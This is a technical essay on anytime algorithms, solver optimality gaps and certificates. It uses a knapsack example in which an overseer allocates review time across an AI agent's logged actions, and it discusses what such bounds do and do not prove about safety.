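# Anytime algorithms and certified suboptimality bounds: what they do and do not guarantee about safety

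## Background: anytime algorithms, optimality gaps and certificates

An anytime algorithm is one that a user can interrupt at any time to get the best answer it has found so far. For example, a route planner might show a workable route within a tenth of a second, then replace it with shorter ones as it finds them. Many planning and scheduling problems have too many possible answers for any program to check them all before someone has to act, so stopping early is often the only option.

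Some programs return an answer with a suboptimality bound, a proven limit on how much worse that answer is than the best possible one. Exact solvers produce these bounds most routinely. Given enough time, an exact solver finds an optimal solution and proves it optimal. If it is stopped early, it can still support a statement like "no plan is more than 2% better than this one". Such statements interest people who have to show that a system is safe.

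### The optimization problem, with an example

An optimization problem consists of variables (the choices left open), constraints (the conditions every acceptable choice must meet) and an objective (the number to maximize or minimize). A choice that meets all the constraints is a feasible solution. The variables, constraints and objective together make up the formulation, which is the version of a real problem that a solver works on.

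Suppose an AI agent has been at work and has left a log of its actions. A human overseer has 50 minutes to review them. Three actions are waiting:

| Action | Estimated harm | Minutes to review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 20 |
| C | 120 | 30 |

The overseer reviews an action completely or not at all, and wants the reviewed actions to add up to as much estimated harm as possible. Let $x_A$ be 1 if the overseer reviews action A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B and C. The formulation is then

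$$\text{maximize } 60x_A + 100x_B + 120x_C$$

$$\text{subject to } 10x_A + 20x_B + 30x_C \le 50, \quad x_A, x_B, x_C \in \{0,1\}.$$

The harm figures are scores on a common scale. A person or another program estimated them beforehand, and the solver uses them as fixed inputs. The 50-minute limit applies to the review, not to the solver's running time.

Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem. With three actions there are eight possible selections, and the overseer could go through them on paper. With sixty actions there are $2^{60}$, more than a billion billion, so the choice of method matters.

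### Heuristics, approximation algorithms and exact solvers

"Take the most harmful actions first until the time runs out" is a heuristic. The lecture slides for an undergraduate algorithms course, *CPSC 327* (2026), describe heuristics as "clever tricks which seem to work well", with no guarantee on running time or the quality of the result. A heuristic may return the best plan every time, but its user has no proof that it does.

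*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 workshop paper that went online much later, distinguishes approximation strategies, which have a well-defined margin of error, from heuristics, whose performance is uncertain. The distinction depends on what people know about a method, so a new analysis can turn a heuristic into an approximation strategy without any change to its code.

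An approximation algorithm, in the now standard sense, comes with a ratio proved in advance for every instance of a problem, meaning every particular set of input data. Righini, in *Approximation algorithms*, calls this an a priori guarantee. For a maximization problem and a ratio $\alpha \ge 1$, the algorithm's solution is always worth at least $1/\alpha$ of the optimum. Because the ratio must hold for the worst possible instance, it can be very loose for an ordinary one. For example, suppose we want to cover $n$ items with as few sets as possible from a given collection. The greedy method, which always picks the set that covers the most uncovered items, never uses more than about $\ln n$ times the minimum number of sets. For a thousand items that factor is 6.9, even on instances where the greedy solution is optimal.

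An exact solver produces its guarantee while it runs, for the instance in front of it. It keeps two values. One belongs to the incumbent, the best feasible solution found so far. The other is the proven bound (solvers call it the dual bound), a value that no feasible solution can beat. The usual way to get it is branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and rules out the parts that cannot contain anything better. When the objective is to be maximized,

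$$\text{incumbent value} \;\le\; \text{optimum} \;\le\; \text{proven bound},$$

and so the incumbent falls short of the optimum by at most the difference between the two outer values. That difference is the optimality gap.

Solvers usually report the gap as a percentage, and the choice of denominator matters. Gurobi's *MIPGap* parameter page, from the manual of a widely used commercial solver, divides by the incumbent's value:

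$$\text{gap} = \frac{|z_P - z_D|}{|z_P|},$$

where $z_P$ is the incumbent's value and $z_D$ the proven bound. (MIP stands for mixed-integer program, a problem in which some variables must take whole-number values, like the yes-or-no choices above.) Imagine a much longer log, an incumbent that covers 400 units of estimated harm, and a proven bound of 500. The absolute gap is 100 and the reported gap is 25%. But the optimum is at most 500, so the incumbent reaches at least 80% of it, and a reader who took "25%" to mean that a quarter of the achievable value might be missing would be slightly off.

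The relative gap can also grow as the solution improves. For example, suppose a cost is being minimized and the bound is −10. If the incumbent improves from 10 to 1, the absolute gap shrinks from 20 to 11, but the relative gap rises from 200% to 1,100%. Gurobi warns that this can happen when the two values have opposite signs. By default, Gurobi stops and reports its result as optimal once the relative gap is below 0.01%. It also stops when the absolute gap falls below $10^{-10}$, according to its *MIPGapAbs* page. "Optimal" in a solver's output therefore normally means "within a very small tolerance of optimal".

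The gap is an upper limit on how far a plan falls short of the optimum, so the actual shortfall can be much smaller. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* describes runs in which the solver finds the optimum early, while the gap is still 40%, and spends the remaining time tightening the bound without changing the plan. Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, report the same pattern for programs that look for the cheapest path through a network: the search usually finds an optimal path before it can prove that the path is optimal. A large gap can therefore mean either a bad plan or a good plan with a loose bound, and the user cannot tell which from the gap alone.

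Gurobi's support page calls the end of this process a "certificate of optimality". Researchers who verify solvers use "certificate" more strictly, to mean a record that lets a separate program check the solver's result without relying on the solver. Checking that a review plan is feasible requires almost no record, since anyone can add up its minutes and see whether they exceed 50. Checking the bound is harder because it applies to every feasible plan, including those the solver never examined, so it requires a written proof that a proof-checking program can follow line by line.

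### Where anytime algorithms came from

The idea of anytime algorithms took shape in the late 1980s among artificial intelligence researchers whose systems had to act under time pressure. One of them, Horvitz, was working on medical decision systems at Stanford. Computer scientists at the time mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, which makes sense if an unfinished computation is worth nothing. Horvitz thought an unfinished computation was often worth something, and used the example of a patient in intensive care to show why.

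A control system there needs the probability that the patient has a certain condition, because the treatment is costly. Random sampling gives a rough estimate that becomes more precise with time. Precision has value, but the patient is struggling to breathe while the computer works. Horvitz therefore multiplied the value of the estimate after time $t$, $V_o(t)$, by a discount factor $D(t)$ that falls from one towards zero:

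$$V_c(t) = D(t)\,V_o(t).$$

The product rises to a peak and then declines. After the peak, the estimate keeps improving, but the result is worth less to the patient. If the patient's condition becomes critical, the discount steepens, and a cruder method that improves faster at the start can be the better choice.

Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the name "anytime algorithms" a year later, in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They described a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has less time for each object when several arrive close together. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that the robot can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they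 stop, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. In a footnote, they cited Horvitz's work as a more general framework for the same problem.

They also drew a curve of an answer's utility against the time spent on it, called the performance profile. A scheduler can use these curves to divide one processor's time among several objects. If returns diminish, it gives each small slice of time to the pending object whose curve is currently rising fastest.

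Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, a distinction the field still uses. An interruptible algorithm has a solution ready whenever the user stops it. A contract algorithm also produces better solutions with more time, but it must be given its total running time in advance and may produce nothing useful if stopped sooner. "Anytime" on its own usually means interruptible.

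A contract algorithm can be turned into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) describes this standard construction. If the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, someone who interrupts just before minute 31 gets the result of the 8-minute run, because the 16-minute run has not finished. An 8-minute contract would have given the same result in about a quarter of the time. With doubling limits, once the first run has finished, the elapsed time is always less than four times the length of the last completed run. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best sequences of limits, both for users with statistical information about the deadline and for users with none.

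By the time Zilberstein (1996) surveyed the field in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, researchers had applied anytime algorithms to signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and repair, and mobile robots. The main open problems had shifted to systems that combine several anytime algorithms and must decide how much time to give each one.

### Three promises that come apart

In Dean and Boddy's description, an anytime algorithm always has an answer available, and that answer improves with time. The description includes no proven bound on how far the answer is from the best one, although the word "anytime" can easily suggest such a bound.

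Availability can be worth very little. In Dean and Boddy's analysis, a procedure that needs a fixed time to compute its result still has an output before then, the null reaction, which is to do nothing. The overseer has the same fallback, since a plan to review no actions fits within the 50 minutes. Problems with tighter constraints may have no such trivial plan, and then even availability can fail. Hansen and Zhou make an explicit exception for the period before the search finds its first solution. Gurobi's *MIPGap* attribute, which a user's program can read during a run, is infinite until the solver has both an incumbent and a bound.

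This happens often enough to show up in benchmarks. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026), from a company that makes optimization software, gave several solvers ten minutes on each of 233 public test problems, excluding those known to have no feasible solution. In the October 2026 results, the open-source solver Cbc found a feasible solution to 191 of them, so it had nothing to return on the other 42. The solver cuOpt, which runs on graphics processors, found one for 232 but proved optimality on only 86. HiGHS, another open-source solver, found feasible solutions to fewer problems than cuOpt (217) but proved optimality on more (128), so a solver that finds more solutions within a time limit doesn't necessarily prove more of them optimal.

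Improvement holds in a narrow sense for any solver that keeps an incumbent, because it replaces the incumbent only with a solution that scores better on the objective. Engineers usually estimate how much the score will improve, and how soon, from performance profiles built on statistics from representative cases, but the case at hand may not be representative. An answer's real value can even fall while its score rises, as with Horvitz's patient or Dean and Boddy's robot, which keeps deliberating about observations that are out of date.

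The proven distance is the rarest of the three. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA*, a 2003 paper on robot planning, say that anytime algorithms can seldom bound their own suboptimality unless the optimal cost is already known. They wanted such a bound because it lets a user judge the current plan, decide whether to keep searching, and budget time for later problems. Their own algorithm supplies one. In an experiment with a simulated 20-joint robot arm, it had found a movement of cost 657 after 90 seconds and proved that this was at most 14.9 times the optimal cost. This bound is valid, but it means only that the optimal cost is between about 44 and 657.

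Such bounds tighten with more time. Hansen and Zhou call their method anytime "in two respects", because both the solution and the bound on its suboptimality improve as the search continues. The same idea is useful outside optimization. In *Bounded Conditioning*, another early paper that went online late, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013) computed upper and lower limits on a probability, for instance in a model of intensive-care problems. The limits approach the exact value as the computation proceeds.

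### Why offer a bound as evidence of safety?

Much of the evidence about safety comes from testing systems, which leaves open the cases nobody tried. A solver's bound looks stronger because it covers every feasible solution of the stated problem, including those the solver never examined. It is also a number, so an auditor can compare it with a limit or track it from month to month. If it comes with a certificate, someone who trusts neither the developer nor the solver can check it. GAMS calls the gap "a proven certificate of quality", where quality means how good the solution is by the objective.

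Suppose a developer runs a solver on the overseer's review problem, using a log of realistic length, and writes in an assurance argument (a structured case, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use) that the review plan is provably within 5% of the best possible. A regulator takes this to mean that the overseer saw nearly all of the serious harm. A newspaper reports that the agent did little damage that went unnoticed, and a customer concludes that the agent is safe to leave running. The solver proved the developer's claim, provided that "best" means best by estimated harm within the time available. The other three claims are about the log, the estimates, the agent and what people did after the review, but the solver had only three columns of data and a time limit. Which claims about safety follow from a solver's bound, and what further premises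 does each of them need?

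## How a solver bounds its own distance from the optimum

A solver bounds its plan's distance from the optimum by solving an easier problem whose answer is certain to be at least as good as the best plan, and measuring the gap between that answer and its own plan. Measuring the distance directly would require the best plan itself.

### Branch and bound on the review problem

The easier problem, called a relaxation, drops some of the original restrictions. Every plan that meets all the original restrictions also meets the remaining ones, so in a maximization problem the relaxation's best value is at least as high as the original's.

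In the review problem, the overseer must review each action completely or not at all. If we drop this restriction, so that reviewing two thirds of an action covers two thirds of its estimated harm, the problem becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that can take any value in a range. Linear programs are much easier to solve than problems with yes-or-no choices, and this one takes a few lines of arithmetic. Each minute of review covers 6 units of harm on action A, 5 on B and 4 on C. The best use of 50 minutes is therefore all of A (10 minutes), all of B (20 minutes) and 20 of C's 30 minutes, which covers 60 + 100 + 80 = 240 units. Dropping the restriction only adds options, so no plan that obeys it can cover more than 240 units.

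The same ranking also gives a first incumbent. Take A, then B, and stop because C no longer fits. This greedy plan covers 160, so the solver can already report that it falls short of the optimum by at most 80. (The cruder rule of taking the most harmful action first would have picked C and B, for a total of 220, which turns out to be optimal.)

To narrow the gap, the solver branches, meaning it divides the plans into groups and relaxes each group separately. Action C is a natural place to divide because the relaxation split it.

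- **Plans without C.** A and B both fit, for a total of 160. The relaxation has returned a whole plan, so no plan without C can do better. It doesn't beat the incumbent, and the solver prunes this group, meaning that it never looks at it again.
- **Plans with C.** C takes 30 minutes. The other 20 go to all of A and half of B, for a total of 120 + 60 + 50 = 230.

Every plan belongs to one of these groups, so no plan can be worth more than 230. The solver then divides the plans with C by whether they include B. Without B, the best plan is {A, C}, worth 180, which becomes the new incumbent. With B, the best plan is {B, C}, worth 220, because B and C use all 50 minutes and leave no room for even a fraction of A. No group remains open, so the solver has proved that 220 is optimal.

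| What the solver has just relaxed | Incumbent | Proven bound | Gap | True shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | {A, B}, 160 | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| Plans without C | {A, B}, 160 | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| Plans with C | {A, B}, 160 | 230 | 70 | 60 |
| Plans with C, without B | {A, C}, 180 | 230 | 50 | 40 |
| Plans with C and B | {B, C}, 220 | 220 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is available only once the search is over. The gap is available throughout. If $z_P$ is the incumbent's value and $u_i$ is the bound on open group $i$ (a group that the solver has neither solved nor pruned), then the proven bound for the whole problem is

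$$z_D = \max\Big(z_P,\; \max_{i\ \text{open}} u_i\Big).$$

A new group inherits its parent's bound until the solver relaxes that group, so the bound stays at 230 in the fourth row. Someone who stops the search there gets the plan {A, C} and a guarantee that no plan is better by more than 50.

Here the solver relaxed five problems to choose among eight selections, which saves little work. Larger problems can save much more. With sixty actions, pruning one group right after the first branching removes $2^{59}$ selections at once. But the solver can prune only if the relaxation is tight enough, and it may not be. Suppose the log contains sixty identical actions, each with 10 units of harm and 2 minutes of review, and the overseer has 59 minutes. Any 29 of them make an optimal plan, worth 290. The relaxation adds half of a thirtieth action and gets a bound of 295. If the solver now branches on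 some action, both groups still have a bound of 295, because the remaining actions are interchangeable with it. The same happens at each further branching until a group has fixed at least thirty actions, so the solver has to go through more than a billion groups before the bound moves. During all that time it would have an optimal plan but report a gap of 5.

Simple arithmetic also settles the same problem. Every total is a multiple of 10, so the upper bound drops from 295 to 290. Much of a commercial solver's work consists of deductions like this, which tighten the relaxation before and during branching.

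The solver also has to choose which open group to relax next. The overall bound can fall only when the solver processes the group with the highest bound, so always picking that group tightens the bound quickly. Following one group down through its subgroups tends to produce complete plans sooner. Solvers mix the two strategies, and the mix affects the plan and the bound a user gets when they interrupt the solver.

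### Bounds from path search

Programs that search for the lowest-cost path through a network, such as route planners, usually get their bounds from the search algorithm A* or one of its relatives. A* keeps an open list of places it has reached but not yet explored from. For each place $n$ it stores $g(n)$, the cost of the best path found so far from the start, and $h(n)$, an estimate of the remaining cost, called a heuristic. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Straight-line distance is an admissible estimate of road distance, and it is also the answer to a relaxed problem in which the driver can leave the roads.

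A* always explores next from the place with the lowest $g(n) + h(n)$. It stops when the goal has the lowest value, and the path it has found is then optimal. Because this can take too long, weighted A* ranks places by $g(n) + w\,h(n)$ instead, with a weight $w$ above 1. The inflated estimate favours places that look close to the goal, so the search usually reaches the goal sooner. The path may no longer be optimal, but its cost is at most $w$ times the optimal cost.

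The proof is short. Let $C^*$ be the cost of an optimal path and $C$ the cost of the path that weighted A* returns. Until the search ends, the open list always contains some place $n$ on an optimal path that the search has already reached at the lowest possible cost, $g^*(n)$. At first this is the start. Whenever the search explores from such a place, one further along the same path takes its role (this requires the search to put a place back on the list if it finds a cheaper way there). For that place,

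$$g^*(n) + w\,h(n) \;\le\; w\,\big(g^*(n) + h(n)\big) \;\le\; w\,C^*.$$

The first inequality holds because $w \ge 1$, and the second because $h$ is admissible. When the search picks the goal, the goal's value is $C$, since no cost remains. The search picks the place on the list with the lowest value, so $C$ is at most the value of $n$, and therefore $C \le w\,C^*$.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal through X or through Y:

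| Via | Cost so far, $g$ | Estimate, $h$ | True remaining cost | Total cost of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

With $w = 2$, X gets the value 2 + 10 = 12 and Y gets 6 + 4 = 10. The search explores from Y, reaches the goal at cost 10, and stops, since 10 is below 12. The proof above guarantees that 10 is at most twice the optimum. The open list gives a tighter bound, because X is still on it with an uninflated value of 7, so no path can cost less than 7. The robot's route therefore costs at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times the optimum, and the true ratio is 1.25.

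ARA*, the algorithm of Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun that planned the robot arm's movement, turns this into an anytime method. It starts with a large weight to find a path quickly, then repeatedly lowers the weight and searches again. Each new search reuses earlier results instead of starting from scratch, and re-examines only the places to which ARA* has since found a lower-cost path. At each stage it can report the smaller of the current weight and the ratio from the open list. Hansen and Zhou's method keeps the weight fixed and continues searching after the first path. Its gap is the cost of the best path so far minus the lowest uninflated value on the open list. In the example, the gap is 10 − 7 = 3 after the first path, and it closes when the search explores from X and finds the route of cost 8.

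The open list does the same job as the open groups in branch and bound. In both methods, the proven bound is the most optimistic value among the remaining possibilities, and it is guaranteed only if no value is worse than the best result its possibility can produce. Suppose someone sets the estimate for X to 9 when the true remaining cost is 6. Even plain A*, following every step correctly, then ranks X at 11, takes the route through Y, and reports a path of cost 10 as optimal, although the path through X costs 8.

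### Restarting with doubling time limits

Branch and bound and ARA* are interruptible once they have a first solution. Restarting a contract algorithm with doubling time limits makes it interruptible too, but it can then take up to four times as long. A short calculation explains the factor of four and why people double the limits instead of, say, tripling them.

Let each limit be $r$ times the one before. In the worst case, the user interrupts just before the run of length $r^{k+1}$ finishes, and has to make do with the result of the run of length $r^k$. The elapsed time is

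$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{k+1} \;<\; \frac{r^{k+2}}{r-1},$$

which is less than $r^2/(r-1)$ times the length of the last completed run. For $r = 3$ this factor is 4.5, because too much of the time goes into a run that never finishes. For $r = 1.5$ it is also 4.5, because too much goes into runs that later ones supersede. The minimum is at $r = 2$, where the factor is exactly 4.

The effect of a fourfold cut in running time depends on the algorithm. If the time needed doubles with each additional action in the log, the algorithm can handle two fewer actions. If the result hardly improves until late in the run and then jumps, the same cut can eliminate nearly all of the improvement. The cut weakens bounds less than one might expect because every run works on the same problem. A user can take the best plan from one run and the tightest bound from another, and the difference between them is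 still a valid gap.

### Optimal eventually, poor when interrupted

An exact solver returns an optimal solution if it runs long enough. This implies very little about what it returns after ten minutes, and on some problems a simple greedy method does much better in that time. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) measured this for programs that learn decision trees.

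A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests, such as whether some measurement is above 4.2. Its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any one case. C4.5, a widely used greedy method, picks the test that best separates the classes at each point and never revisits its choice. ConTree, an exact method that Brita, van der Linden and Demirović published in 2025, searches for the tree of a given depth that makes the fewest errors on the training data. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, though the difference reached 10 points on some datasets.

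The exact methods use branch and bound to minimize error. Each question splits the data into two parts, and the program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the error of the best subtree for each part. If the lower bounds for one question add up to more than the upper bounds for another, the program can discard the first question. ConTree has a further rule for questions that differ only in their threshold. Moving a threshold past ten observations moves those ten from one part to the other, so the smallest possible number of errors can fall by at most ten. If the best subtrees for one threshold make 50 errors, and the program already has a tree that makes 30, then no threshold within 20 observations of that one can beat the existing tree.

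These rules are sound, but ConTree's search order is a problem. It works depth-first, fully optimizing the left half of a tree before starting on the right half. If the user interrupts it, the tree is often lopsided, with much work done on one side and almost none on the other.

Kiossou and colleagues changed the order. Their program, CA-ConTree, uses limited discrepancy search. It ranks the possible questions by a greedy score and assumes that a good tree departs from the ranking in only a few places. It has one budget for measurements chosen out of order and another for thresholds. Both are zero on the first pass, and later passes set them to (1,0), (0,1), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2) and so on. On a dataset they used to compare schedules, this schedule worked better than adding one to both budgets at every pass, which stalled early, or doubling both, which tended to trap the search in unpromising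 regions.

Once the budgets cover every question, the search is complete and the tree is optimal. An earlier pass proves nothing about the trees it skipped. It also applies the threshold rule with provisional error counts, which may still be too high, so it may discard a threshold that a full search would have kept. The user gets better early answers but no proof until the search is complete.

To compare whole runs, the researchers used the primal integral. Let $c(t)$ be the number of errors of the best tree found by time $t$, and $c^*$ the number for the optimal tree, or for the best known tree if nobody knows the optimum. The primal gap $p(t)$ is 1 until the program has a solution, and after that

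$$p(t) = \frac{|c(t) - c^*|}{|c(t)|}, \qquad P(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,dt.$$

Dividing $P(T)$ by $T$ gives the average gap over the run, which is the gap a user can expect when interrupting the program at a random moment. Suppose two solvers both reach the optimum during a ten-minute run. The first has no solution for one minute, then one with a gap of 20% until minute five, then the optimum. Its primal integral is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 minutes, an average gap of 18%. The second has no solution until it finds the optimum at minute six, so its average gap is 60%. Dean and Boddy's performance profile shows the same information as a curve, which the primal integral condenses into one number.

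The primal gap is a benchmarking tool. A user cannot compute it during a run because it requires $c^*$. The optimality gap is a different measure that uses a proven bound in place of $c^*$.

The comparison covered 16 public datasets with a limit of 600 seconds. For trees of depth 4, ConTree's average primal integral was 93.8 after 5 seconds and 54.2 after 600. These figures appear to be percentages averaged over time, since C4.5 returns one tree immediately and then stops, and its figure is the same at every time limit. C4.5 scored 40.8, so ConTree, the exact method, was still worse on average over the full ten minutes than C4.5, the greedy one. CA-ConTree's figure fell from 33.5 after 5 seconds to 14.6 after 600. At depth 5, the figures after 600 seconds were 79.8 for ConTree, 50.2 for C4.5 and 24.8 for CA-ConTree. The researchers also gave ConTree a greedy ranking of questions without changing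 its depth-first order. At depth 4 that improved its final figure only from 54.2 to 50.5, so most of CA-ConTree's benefit seems to come from its search order.

They then tested the trees on data that the programs had not trained on, again with 600 seconds each. Accuracy on three of the datasets was as follows:

| Dataset | Depth limit | C4.5 | ConTree | CA-ConTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bean | 5 | 0.891 | 0.722 | 0.903 |
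| bean | 6 | 0.897 | 0.582 | 0.908 |
| magic | 5 | 0.820 | 0.732 | 0.846 |
| magic | 6 | 0.841 | 0.716 | 0.854 |
| segment | 5 | 0.914 | 0.964 | 0.944 |
| segment | 6 | 0.937 | 0.739 | 0.947 |

A tree of depth 6 can do everything that a tree of depth 5 can, so raising the depth limit cannot worsen the optimum on the training data. ConTree's results still got worse, because the search was larger and ConTree was further from finishing it. At depth 6, its accuracy was lower than C4.5's on 11 of the 16 datasets, higher on three, and the same on two. Accuracy on new data also depends on how well a tree generalizes, but the primal integrals, which use only training errors, support the same conclusion.

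CA-ConTree did not clearly outperform C4.5. At depth 6, it was ahead on nine datasets and behind on six, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Kiossou and colleagues acknowledge that ConTree remains the better choice for proving optimality on shallow trees.

Other methods balance early answers and proof differently. The SPLIT algorithms of Babbar and colleagues search exhaustively only in the upper levels of the tree, where a bad greedy choice does the most harm, and choose greedily below. They run over a hundred times faster than the exact methods and lose very little accuracy, but give up the proof that the whole tree is optimal. *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026) keeps the proof by using two estimates of how much error a part of the tree will add. One is admissible, meaning it is never too high, and the search stops only when this estimate shows that nothing better remains. The other may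 be too high and is used only to choose what to examine next. If it is wrong, the search takes longer but still cannot report a suboptimal tree as optimal.

### What the complexity results of 2026 change

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several long-standing questions about how hard optimization problems are. The results concern worst cases, meaning the hardest instances of each size. They change what people can say in advance about how solvers will perform, but they do not affect any correctly computed gap.

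The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI disproved it in October. According to Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the new algorithm takes time

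$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $m$ conditions, and the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it works no differently from trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. That is far more than any computer could store. Fortnow notes that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. Subset Sum is close to the review problem, and amounts to asking whether some set of actions would fill the 50 minutes exactly. Fortnow's web index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate algorithm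 for Subset Sum that takes time $2^{0.49n}$, compared with roughly $2^{0.5n}$ for the previous best. For sixty numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about one and a half times as fast.

The refutation matters more for theorems that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many of them state that no algorithm can do much better than the known ones on some problem. Those conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they will need proofs that don't rely on the hypothesis.

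Whether P equals NP is still an open question. If they differ, as most researchers believe, then no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem such as the knapsack in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). Aaronson (2026), a prominent theorist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that it rose to 96% after a related result in November.

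OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also released in October, concerns approximation ratios, the guarantees that hold for every instance. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof implies that for a range of problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the optimum than a semidefinite relaxation does. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each yes-or-no variable with a vector, and is often tighter than a linear one. The standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s that uses this relaxation always achieves at least 87.8% of the optimum. The proof implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage on every network, unless P equals NP.

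The theorem rules out only fast algorithms that guarantee more than 87.8% on every network. A solver can still do better on a particular network. If a network has 500 links and the solver finds a division in which all of them run between the groups, the gap is zero, since no division can have more than 500.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming among OpenAI's releases of November 24. This is the result closest to the inner workings of a solver, because branch and bound solves a linear program for each group that it relaxes. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that polynomial-time methods have existed since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but that their number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. In a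 strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Such an algorithm could in principle reduce the computation each relaxation needs in the worst case, but the log of sixty identical actions was so slow because of the number of relaxations, which the algorithm does not reduce.

The same release showed that the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, can need more than polynomially many steps if it only moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. Huiberts thinks this result has limited practical relevance. The smallest example has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions (a figure that came from an AI model), and real implementations differ from the textbook method, for instance by changing the data slightly.

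A worst-case theorem therefore covers every instance of a problem, while a proven gap covers only the instance being solved. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but five small relaxations were enough to prove that {B, C} is the best review plan, and that proof holds however long other instances take to solve. Closing the gap on Monday's log doesn't guarantee that the solver will close it on Tuesday's, even if the two logs are equally long. For simple knapsack problems, approximation algorithms can guarantee in advance any chosen percentage of the optimum below 100, though higher percentages require more running time. For many planning and scheduling problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can offer that guarantee unless P equals NP. A developer who relies on a solver for those problems can report the gap it reached last night, but also needs a rule for what to do if the gap is still wide at the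 deadline.

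## How an optimality claim is checked independently

Calling a plan optimal means claiming that a plan this good exists and that no better plan does. The plan {B, C} proves the first claim by itself, but it does not show that no other plan covers more than 220. A reader who did not follow the search has to trust the solver on the second claim, unless the solver also outputs a proof.

### Certifying algorithms

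*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls a program certifying if each output comes with an easily checked certificate, or witness, for that output. A checker reads the input, output and witness, then accepts or rejects, so the user doesn't have to understand the program that produced the output.

Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, came to this idea through a bug. Their software library had a function that tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the function had answered "no", along with a drawing of it without crossings. The function gave users a layout to check only when it answered "yes". Mehlhorn and Näher needed several days to find the error. They then changed the function so that each "no" identifies a part of the network with one of two known shapes, neither of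 which can be drawn without a crossing.

The survey's example for optimality is matching, the task of pairing up as many nodes of a network as possible, where only linked nodes can form a pair and no node can be in two pairs. Suppose a program finds five pairs in a network with 12 nodes, leaving two nodes unpaired. The witness is a number on each node. Four nodes have a 1, three have a 2, and every link either touches a node with a 1 or joins two nodes with a 2. Each node with a 1 can be in only one pair, which allows at most four pairs, and the three nodes with a 2 can form at most one pair among themselves. So no matching has more than five pairs. It is hard to prove that such numbers exist for every network, but a user doesn't need that proof to check this claim.

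### Checking the review plan by hand

The review problem has a similar witness. Put a price on the overseer's time, say 4 units of harm per minute. Action A takes 10 minutes, which cost 40, and covers 60 units, so it is worth 20 more than its time. Action B is also worth 20 more than its time (100 − 80), and action C is worth exactly its time (120 − 120). The harm that any plan covers is the price of its minutes plus the surpluses of its actions. No plan uses more than 50 minutes or collects more than both surpluses, so no plan covers more than

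$$50 \times 4 + 20 + 20 = 240.$$

This is the bound that the solver got from its first relaxation, but here nobody has to solve anything to confirm it. Mathematicians call the price a dual solution, hence the name "dual bound". If action $i$ covers $v_i$ units of harm in $t_i$ minutes, then for any price $\lambda \ge 0$

$$\sum_i v_i x_i \;\le\; 50\lambda + \sum_i \max(0,\; v_i - \lambda t_i).$$

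A price of 3 gives a bound of 250, and a price of 5 gives 260. A badly chosen price loosens the bound but never makes it false, so checking the bound doesn't require knowing where the price came from.

No price gives a bound below 240, because the relaxation really does reach 240. To certify 220, the witness has to divide the plans as branch and bound did:

- **Plans without C** cover at most 60 + 100 = 160.
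- **Plans with C but without B** cover at most 120 + 60 = 180.
- **Plans with both B and C** already cover 220 and have no minutes left. At a price of 6 per minute, A has no surplus, so the bound is 220 + 0 × 6 + 0 = 220.

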